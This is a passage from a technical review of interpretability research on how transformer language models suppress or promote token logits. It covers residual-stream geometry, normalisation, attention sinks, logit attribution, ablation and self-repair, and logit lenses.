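In high-dimensional spaces, a vector can be almost at right angles to an unembedding vector and still change the logit a lot. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions. Llama's average cosine of −0.060 is almost four times as large in magnitude, and those of the other two models are even larger.

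Suppose again that the unembedding vector has length 1, and that the interference vector is as long as the original state. In 4,096 dimensions, a random interference vector would typically change the logit by about 1 point up or down. A cosine of −0.060 between the interference and unembedding vectors would lower the logit by 3.8 points, and a cosine of −0.146 would lower it by 9.3 points. If another token's logit stayed the same, a fall of 9.3 points would divide the right answer's odds against that token by more than 10,000.

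A cosine of −1 is also too strict a test for direct suppression. It would require the false claim to change only the strength of one answer in the state, but the claim also adds words, topics and grammar that the model has to represent. Suppose an attention head subtracts exactly the right answer's unembedding vector, and other components add unrelated changes seven times as long. The cosine for the total change would be −0.14, even though the head suppresses the answer as directly as any component could.

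The random baseline is also weak because real token vectors do not point in random directions. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in 13 models, most of them older and smaller than the ones Zhang and Lin used. The average ranged from 0.02 to 0.53 across the models and was 0.27 in GPT-2 Small, which also uses these vectors for unembedding. If an interference vector points away from the direction that most tokens share, its cosine with nearly all of them will be negative, and the right answer may lose nothing relative to the rest.

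Zhang and Lin could have checked this by measuring the cosine between $\Delta$ and other tokens' vectors, especially that of the wrong answer the model adopted. They used only the right answer's vector, so they showed that its logit fell but not how much of the change in the model's answer came from raising the wrong answer's logit. A true or irrelevant claim of similar length would also be a useful control, since any added sentence moves the state.

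They also found that the cosine predicts the fall in the logit with an $R^2$ of 0.90 in Qwen and 0.87 in GLM. They take this as evidence that direction dominates, but the formula for $z'$ already contains the cosine. If the norm ratio is near 1 and the relative length of $\Delta$ varies little, the fall in the logit must be almost proportional to the cosine, whatever mechanism produced it. The regression confirms that length varied too little to matter much, which the norm ratios had already shown.

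### When subtracting a token's vector has no effect

Zhang and Lin reject direct suppression partly because, they argue, subtracting the right answer's unembedding vector is ineffective under RMSNorm. But their derivation proves only that subtracting a fraction of the state itself has no effect, since this changes the state's length but not its direction. The two subtractions are the same only if the state is parallel to the right answer's vector, which Zhang and Lin assume is approximately true.

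In the two-entry example, a state of (0, 4) is parallel to the wrong token's vector. Subtracting 2 from that token's entry leaves (0, 2), which normalises to the same direction, so the subtraction has no effect. The same subtraction turns a state of (3, 4) by 19.4 degrees. Even a parallel state reverses direction if a component subtracts more than the whole entry.

Real final states are probably far from parallel to any token's vector. With 4,096 dimensions and unembedding vectors of length 1, a parallel state would give its token a logit of 64, but a lead of 14 is already enough to make one token about a million times as probable as another. Zhang and Lin's averages also do not fit the assumption that the state is parallel. If a state parallel to the right answer's vector kept its length, an interference cosine of −0.146 would mean that it turned by only 17 degrees, which would lower the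 logit by just 4%. In GLM, an addition at that angle could shorten a parallel state by at most about 1%, but the norm ratio of 1.06 means that the state became almost 6% shorter.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and measured the angle between the predicted token's unembedding vector and the directions along which states differ most from prompt to prompt. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged between 84 and 87 degrees across layers, depending on the set of prompts, and between 73 and 82 degrees at the last layer. Most of the difference between states therefore has little direct effect on the predicted token's logit.

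A large turn of the whole state may therefore hardly change the logit of interest. Marín's cosines of 0.65 to 0.80 between forced right and wrong answers correspond to large angles, but the angles alone do not show that the state turned away from either answer. Guda points out in a blog post about the work that a token ranks first when its logit is higher than every other token's, which depends on the state's angles to many unembedding vectors at once.

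In the same study, Guda scrambled up to 12 high-variance directions at right angles to the predicted token's vector, about 70% of the way through the network. This left the state's component along that vector unchanged, yet the first word of the continuation differed in 64% of prompts. The scrambling can favour competing tokens directly, and it also changes the input to the remaining layers.

### Length matters before the last layer

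The layers inside the network usually normalise their input too, so a single attention or feed-forward layer responds only to the direction of the residual stream. But the layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the longer that stream is, the less the addition turns it.

Suppose a later layer adds (2, 0) to the state (3, 4), giving (5, 4), which normalises to (0.78, 0.62). If the state is halved first, the same addition gives (3.5, 2), which normalises to (0.87, 0.50). Halving the state doubles the weight of everything later layers add relative to it, so it has no effect at the last layer, where only normalisation follows.

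The residual stream tends to grow longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that even additions at right angles to the stream lengthen it, and that only additions pointing consistently against it would offset the growth. In its experiments, the stream in standard models was up to 120 times as long as in models designed not to depend on its length. A late suppressing component therefore has to write a longer vector than an early one to turn the stream by the same angle.

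Some experimental models remove length from the process entirely. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, build on a design called GeoNorm, which keeps the stream at the same length in every layer. It discards the part of a layer's output $F$ that lies along the current state $h$, and then turns the state towards what is left. In the variant that performed best, the new state is

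$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h + a z}{\lVert h + a z\rVert}, \qquad z = F - \frac{h \cdot F}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

where $a$ is a learned step size. If $h$ is (3, 4) and a layer outputs (0, −2), then $z$ is (0.96, −0.72). With a step size of 1, the new state is (3.85, 3.19). The layer wrote only against the wrong token, but the right token's entry rose as well, because the state had to keep its length of 5.

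In models with up to 36 layers, trained on 6.55 billion tokens, these designs reached lower losses than the standard design at 24 and 36 layers. So a network can learn to give unlikely tokens low probabilities without changing the length of its residual stream. This result does not favour the rotation account, because the layers may still subtract the directions of particular tokens, and the model turns every such subtraction into a rotation.

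### Changing direction and length separately

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested how much each property matters by disturbing them separately. They either turned the states in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M in a random direction or lengthened or shortened them at random. For a fair comparison, they moved each state by the same distance $\delta$ in both conditions. If the state $h$ has length $r$, this requires a rotation by the angle $\theta$ or a multiplication by $m$, where

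$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2r^2}, \qquad m = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{r}$$

The states in these layers typically have lengths of 15 to 25. Moving a state of length 20 by a distance of 1 can turn it by about 3 degrees or change its length by 5%. Vardhan and Teja measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Without any disturbance, it was 4.107.

| Distance | Added loss, length changed | Added loss, direction changed | Ratio |
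|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Normalisation explains part of the difference, because it removes almost all of a small change in a state's length before the next layer but keeps a change in its direction. A disturbance of 5 units grew to 123.8 units by the last layer when it began as a turn, and to 38.9 units when it began as a change in length.

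The vector's length mattered more than its direction on a test of grammar. The undisturbed model preferred sentences such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" in 89.5% of cases. At a distance of 5, changing the length reduced this to 69.1%, while changing the direction reduced it only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length helps to record a word's position in the grammatical structure of its sentence. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.14 between the two, which accounts for just 2% of the variation in length. The difference may also arise because the test compares two nearly identical sentences, so a random turn could make both much less probable without changing which one the model prefers.

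The loss result held in the larger Pythia-1.4B and in OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta. It reversed in TinyLlama, a small model that uses RMSNorm, where small changes in length did about five times as much damage as turns of the same size. TinyLlama differs from Pythia in more than its normalisation, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models in general depend more on direction than on length. It also used random turns, whereas a network that suppresses a token would turn its state in a particular direction.

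Guda also compared changing a vector's direction with changing its length, in ten instruction-tuned models. At one early layer, Guda altered the part of the state that lay outside at most 29 of its thousands of directions. Halving the length of this part gave an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.047 from the normal prediction. Scrambling its direction while roughly preserving its length gave 2.8, about 60 times as much. But Guda did not ensure that both changes moved the state the same distance. If the scrambled part ended up pointing in an unrelated direction, it moved almost three times as far as the halved part.

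### Steering by angle and by length

Researchers can steer a model towards a concept, such as positive sentiment, by adding a vector to its internal state. Simple addition changes both the state's angle and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

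They first tested where the models store the information by training linear classifiers on four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Some classifiers used the full states, some used the states rescaled to length 1, and some used only the lengths. The first two were about equally accurate, while those trained on length alone did little better than chance. This agrees with Marín's finding that right and wrong answers move the state about equally far, but their test concerns broad properties of text rather than individual tokens.

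They then steered the state three quarters of the way through each network. If $r$ is the original length, $s$ the direction of the concept and $v$ the direction of everything else in the state, the steered state is

$$y = m\,r\left(c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v\right)$$

The number $c$ sets the cosine between the new state and the concept, and $m$ changes the length but not the angle. At $c = 0.7$, increasing $m$ from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed steering scores by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Keeping the length constant was therefore not the best choice for strong steering.

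Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state of fixed length has limited room, so a strongly expressed concept leaves too little for the rest of the context. If the state starts at right angles to the concept, the formula implies that turning it to $c = 0.7$ at constant length shortens everything else in it to 71% of its original length. With $m = 1.2$, the rest keeps 86% of its length. Adding the concept vector until the state reaches the same angle leaves the rest at full length and makes the whole state 1.4 times as long. This method also did much less damage than rotation at constant length.

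The next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same vector after normalisation whatever $m$ is. The extra length can only help by making the existing state larger relative to what the last quarter of the layers adds. The steering experiment thus shows a rotation that attenuates in the second sense in a real network. Turning the state strongly towards one concept at constant length shortens the vectors that carry everything else, including any that favour particular tokens.

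### Attention sinks that shorten a head's output

Many attention heads, such as those in GPT-2 medium, shrink their output before the final layer by attending mostly to the first token of the text, whose vector is very short. Researchers call this token an attention sink and have often seen it as a passive place to put unneeded attention.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026) found in *Contribution Weights* that the vector heads read from the sink also points partly against the vectors they read from other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors from ordinary tokens have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another, while the sink's vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with them. Small amounts of attention to many irrelevant tokens add up in the direction their vectors share, and the sink's vector cancels some of the total.

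They approximate the length of a head's output as

$$\lVert o\rVert \approx \sqrt{a^2 s^2 + 2a(1-a)\,g + (1-a)^2 k^2}$$

where $a$ is the share of attention on the sink, $s$ is the length of the sink's vector, $k$ is the average length of the other tokens' vectors, and $g$ is the average dot product between the sink's vector and the others. A negative $g$ means that they oppose each other. In the head they plot, the output is shortest when the sink receives much of the attention but not all of it. If the sink received all of it, only the sink's own vector would remain.

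Cunningham and Cirone attribute this minimum to the opposition between the vectors, but their formula gives a minimum whenever $g$ is smaller than $s^2$, even if the vectors are at right angles. When $k$ is 1, $s$ is 0.3 and the cosine is −0.2, the output reaches its minimum length of 0.27 when the sink receives 88% of the attention. With the same $k$ and $s$ but vectors at right angles, the minimum is 0.29, when the sink receives 92%. In this example, most of the shortening comes from moving attention to a short vector, and the opposition adds a little.

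An experiment tested whether the sink's vector matters by shrinking it towards zero in layers 2 to 30 while leaving the attention weights unchanged. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, so the sink does more than absorb unneeded attention. But shrinking it also removed a nearly constant vector that later layers may have learned to depend on, and that loss could raise perplexity even if cancelling the other tokens' contributions served no purpose.

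*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) compares attention sinks with outlier dimensions, the few entries of a state that are extremely large. A sink takes up a share of the attention, which leaves less for the other tokens. An outlier dimension takes up part of the length that RMSNorm allows, which shrinks the other entries. Both contribute little themselves, because the sink has a short vector and the model multiplies the outlier dimension by a small learned constant. When researchers removed the normalisation, the outliers disappeared, but the models performed worse or became less stable.

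A sink shortens one head's output, and the final normalisation cannot undo this because it rescales the whole stream at once. Suppose a head would add (0, 2) to a stream of (3, 2), giving (3, 4). If the sink shortens that output to (0, 0.5), the final state is (3, 2.5). After normalisation, the wrong token's logit falls from 0.80 to 0.64, and the right token's rises from 0.60 to 0.77. Cunningham and Cirone measured the lengths of head outputs and the model's perplexity, but not the logits of individual tokens, so their experiments do not show how often a sink makes a wrong token less likely.

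## What attribution and ablation can establish

Attenuation and promotion can produce exactly the same probabilities, so the evidence for either has to come from tools for examining individual components. But direct logit attribution can give a negative score to a component unrelated to the token in question, ablation can understate a component's role because other components compensate for its removal, and the logit lens can give misleading results for states far from the output.

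### The sign of a contribution

Suppose a component adds 3 to the correct token's logit and nothing to the other two, and the final logits are 3, 2 and 0. In raw logits, this looks like promotion. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so researchers often measure contributions relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change a contribution's sign.

| Baseline | Right | Wrong | Irrelevant |
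|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the vocabulary | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average weighted by probability | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| The right token | 0 | −3 | −3 |

All four rows describe the same change in the probabilities. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the second row's method, shifting the logits so that their average is zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gets the same result by subtracting the average unembedding vector from each token's own. Both methods are reasonable, but they give this component a score of −1 for a wrong token whose logit it did not change.

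Using no baseline doesn't solve the problem. Kadav and colleagues subtracted the same vector $m$ from every unembedding vector without changing a model's predictions. If a component's output is $o$, its contribution to token $i$ changes from $w_i \cdot o$ to

$$(w_i - m)\cdot o = w_i \cdot o - m \cdot o$$

Two models that behave identically can therefore give the same component opposite signs.

A score's sign is most informative when a component moves a few tokens and shifts the rest by about the same amount. Raising one token in a vocabulary of 50,257 by 3 points raises the average by only 0.00006, so the other tokens' scores stay close to zero. But raising half the vocabulary by 2 points gives the other half a score of −1. The evidence about L10H7's output holds up well because it ranks a token's score among those of all the others, and a shift common to all of them doesn't change the ranking.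 Nor does such a shift change the skew and kurtosis that define suppression neurons. The near-zero scores that Geva and colleagues found for tokens falling from first place are weaker evidence of no suppression, because if the same neurons raised most other tokens, a token with a score of zero would be suppressed relative to them.

Oskin added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. Those against it were typically seven times the net total, so a net contribution of 10 points would consist of about 80 points in favour and 70 against. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to carrying and organising information in the residual stream, rather than to suppression. In a model built like GPT-2 Small, a fixed linear function of the incoming state accounts for three quarters of what a layer adds, whatever the model is about to predict.

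Oskin also looked for components that suppress a particular wrong token. In each model, he compared 100 pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. The token that lost in one passage had won in the other, so it was a serious candidate. The components' net contribution to the losing token was still positive in at least 95% of pairs, and Oskin concludes that such tokens lose because the winner gets more support, not because the model suppresses them. But a positive contribution here means only that the components favour a token over the average token in the vocabulary, which should be true of almost any plausible candidate.

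The removal test is better evidence for promotion than for suppression. Removing eight components that promoted the winner changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight that suppressed the loser made the loser win in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that removing suppressors would have the same effect for any token.

### Fixed normalisation and direct effects

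Direct logit attribution treats the final normalisation factor as fixed, but each component affects it. In the two-token example, suppose a head adds (3, 0) to a state of (3, 4), giving (6, 4), and normalisation then scales the result to length 1.

| | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the head | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Logit with the head | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
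| True direct effect | +0.23 | −0.25 | +0.48 |
| Effect according to attribution | +0.42 | 0 | +0.42 |

Attribution captures none of the fall in the wrong token's logit, because the head lowered that logit only by making the whole state longer. It measures the difference between the two tokens' logits much more accurately.

Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attributed effect on the correct token's logit with the effect of subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

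The pattern of effects across tokens may be more reliable than their size. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined neurons in late layers that raise or lower the logits of two-digit years. Projecting the neurons' outputs through the unembedding gave nearly the same pattern as measuring their direct effects by patching, but the magnitudes differed.

Attribution also does not show why a component wrote what it did. Suppose an early head adds (0, 2) to the stream for a middle layer to use, and a later component removes it to free the space. Attribution gives the early head +2 for the wrong token and the later component −2. The early head seems to promote the token and the later component seems to suppress it, although neither contribution is related to the prediction. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes this kind of erasure in a small four-layer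 model and warns that it can mislead researchers about both components.

Other attribution methods can miss suppression altogether. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces a token's logit back through the network and acknowledges that its method overlooks heads such as L10H7 because it stops at the logits.

### What the residual stream is linear in

Researchers often justify attribution and the logit lens by saying that the residual stream is linear. Hewitt asks in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* what it is supposed to be linear in. The final state $h$ is indeed the sum of everything the layers add, with a weight of 1 on each addition. But the later additions depend on the earlier ones. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ after layer $q$, the final state becomes

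$$h' = h + v + \sum_{j>q} (c_j' - c_j)$$

where $c_j$ is what layer $j$ originally added and $c_j'$ is what it adds now. Feed-forward layers and normalisation both respond non-linearly, so nothing in the design guarantees that the last term is small or predictable.

Hewitt also argues that even a network without residual connections is linear in this weak sense. Its final state is a sum of layer outputs with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on all the others, so the sum gives no information about the earlier layers. The only useful linear step is the last one, from the normalised final state to the logits. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but treats this as an experimental finding that researchers must establish separately for each method.

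Direct logit attribution measures what each component contributed in one run of a model, but it can't predict what would happen if a component were missing. Oskin compared attribution with ablation in the GPT-2-sized model. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to the predicted token lowered its logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. The remaining components compensated for the rest of the expected drop.

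### Self-repair

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of such self-repair. An early component adds $x$ to a token's logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Removing the later component raises the logit by $0.7x$. If we measured each component's contribution by the effect of removing it, we would get $0.3x$ for the early one and $-0.7x$ for the later one. These add up to $-0.4x$, but together the components raise the logit by $0.3x$.

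In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that activation patching has the same problem. Its estimate of one component's effect also includes that component's interactions with others, which can hide the component or exaggerate its importance.

McDougall and colleagues studied self-repair in GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They removed the three heads that mainly copy "Mary" to the output and measured how every later head's contribution changed. L10H7 and L11H10 normally lower the logit of "Mary". With much less copying to suppress, they lowered it less, which accounted for 39% of the total self-repair.

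Most of the rest came from backup heads, which pay less attention to a name when the main heads are already copying it. When the main heads are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it themselves. For most backup heads, removing the signal's component along the unembedding vector of "Mary" made little difference, so they must respond to other information.

Ablating one component at a time misses many backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads in GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one and checked where eight known backup heads fell. A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. It did so 94% of the time when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed.

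Ablation can also understate the effect of suppressing heads. Without L10H7, the copied token keeps a higher logit, and L11H10 often suppresses it more strongly than before. Suppression also fades as the copying stops. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed from Pythia-410M, one after another, ten heads that retrieve earlier tokens, and copy suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth.

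Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda found it in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they removed a head that had been raising it. Part of the self-repair came from a few neurons that had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less after its removal. Which neurons did this depended on the text. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

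They attributed another part to LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation enlarges what remains. They roughly estimated that this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens it helped most. Suppose that the right token has a logit of 15, a rival has 13, and a head contributes 0.5 to the right token alone. If removing the head also enlarges everything else by 2%, the right token's logit falls to 14.79 instead of 14.5. But the rival's rises to 13.26, so the right token's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.53, close to the 1.5 it would be without rescaling.

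### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the opposition exists before any ablation, which only releases it, whereas the word "repair" suggests that components detect the damage and react. They asked Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models whether statements were true, using pairs that differed in one fact. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

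Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers changed their activations gradually. At $\lambda = 1$ a core neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation from the paired statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer approximately followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

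If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component takes 2 points off the right answer's lead in a normal run, contributes nothing when the core signal is neutral, and adds 2 points when the signal is reversed. A component that switched on only when the core signal was disrupted would produce a bent line rather than a straight one. Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

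This supports one part of the attenuation account, since components do oppose a favoured answer during normal operation. But the researchers analysed only pairs that the models answered correctly, so these components were opposing right answers. Like L10H7, they respond to a signal rather than an error. The proportion of negative slopes may be unusual, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs raise or lower words related to truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task followed the same law, all with negative slopes. These results do not rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

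Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Much of the gap probably comes from their different measures. Rushing and Nanda tracked one token's logit, which rescaling can change a lot, while Ahmad and colleagues tracked the difference between right and wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues also found that replacing a neuron's activation with its average does not reliably neutralise it. For some pairs, the average corresponded to a $\lambda$ of magnitude as high as 5.1, well beyond a full reversal.

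### Layers that undo the previous layer's work

A negative output can also be part of a routine pattern in which neighbouring layers partly cancel each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared what different layers add to the residual stream for about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote at right angles or reinforced each other. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each network and absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

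If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. In 4,096 dimensions, independent random vectors would almost never have a cosine below −0.1. The cosine is less unusual, though still notable, when the comparison allows for the directions each layer usually writes in. Training creates the pattern, which was missing from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%.

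Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by changing the strength of the first layer's output before it reached the second. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that strength. When they removed the first layer's output completely, the second layer's output often pointed in the direction of the missing vector, especially early in the network.

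They also approximated a layer's response by a matrix, the Jacobian, which gives the change in its output for a small change in its input. Its eigenvalues show how strongly the layer reinforces or opposes changes in particular directions. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer removes the change, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and 0.5 means it increases the change by half. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues for the main directions of the first layer's output clustered around −1 and 0.5. The second layer was removing some directions and strengthening others, rather than just shrinking them all.

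Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. This would resemble the attenuation account, but they did not test it. Their experiments measure whole vectors, so they don't show whether the removed directions belong to wrong tokens, right tokens or no particular token.

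A middle layer that writes against a token may therefore be removing part of the previous layer's output, and a layer that writes in favour of a token may be adding something that the next layer will remove. Zhou and colleagues studied negation by reading attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 of two 32-layer models from affected families, so finding "solid" in one of those outputs does not show that it remained after the next layer. This exchange between layers is absent in GPT-2, so it can't account for the evidence from that model, and it is weaker in the late layers where suppression neurons are most common.

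### How far to trust a lens

The logit lens is exact at the last layer and becomes less reliable at earlier layers. If an intermediate state encodes information in different directions than the final state does, the unembedding can assign a low logit to a token the model has not suppressed. Oskin found that in the GPT-2-sized model, a vector added before the second layer retained about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third of the layers retained up to eight tenths.

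The tuned lens, which dates from 2023, trains a correction for each layer so that the layer's prediction matches the model's final output. This fixes some misleading readings, but the correction can use any information that predicts the output, including information that the model does not use in that way. Oskin objects that a trained lens is a second model that researchers then have to understand.

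Oskin's alternative requires no training. He places each token at the same position in many texts and averages the states that reach a given layer, which produces a table of how that layer represents each token. To test the table, he checked whether what one component writes matches what a later component reads. When he decoded the first component with the unembedding and the later one with its own layer's table, the correlation was −0.02, which would suggest no connection. When he used the later layer's table for both, it was 0.28. A token can therefore be missing from a logit lens reading because the lens uses the wrong coordinates.

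Anthropic researchers introduced another method in 2026, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how later layers will transform an intermediate state. An independent attempt to reproduce its advantage over the older logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's eventual top token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. More data and different settings did not change the outcome. This is weak evidence about larger models, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and the replication fitted the Jacobian lens on far fewer texts than the original work did.

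One variant in that test appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all common fillers such as commas and spaces. A lens that favours common tokens will score well on average and make rare tokens look suppressed at every layer.

### Claims that survive

The best evidence for attenuation avoids most of these problems. When Dahiya and Blondin copied a suppressing head from a fully trained Pythia model into an early checkpoint, the early model began to prefer the correct name. They compared the logits of two names, so any shift shared by all tokens cancels out, and they added a head instead of inferring its role from the effects of removing it. L10H7's weights are separate evidence of which tokens it suppresses. Estimates of how much a head lowers a token's logit in a normal run are less reliable, especially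 when they come from ablation.

The evidence for promotion that holds up comes from interventions that change which token the model ranks highest. When Zhou and colleagues limited the attention that promotes "frog", the models answered more negated prompts correctly. But comparing "frog" with "dog" can't show whether the network lowered one or raised the other. Researchers would need to compare both with a large set of unrelated tokens. Attenuation is the simpler description if "frog" falls relative to nearly all of those tokens, and promotion is simpler if "dog" rises relative to nearly all of them.

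The evidence for whole-vocabulary adjustments is the least affected by the limits of attribution and ablation. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues ablated in GPT-2 Small are in the last feed-forward layer, so no later head or neuron could compensate. They also compared the results with normalisation free to change and held fixed, which measured the effect that attribution leaves out. Scaling all the logits changes the differences between them, so no choice of baseline can remove this effect.

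Marín measured lengths and angles directly from the internal states, without a lens or a baseline, so these measurements remain valid, but they are not evidence that the model rejects wrong answers. The commitment ratios, however, depend on the logit lens, and the patching experiment could not have identified a responsible layer.
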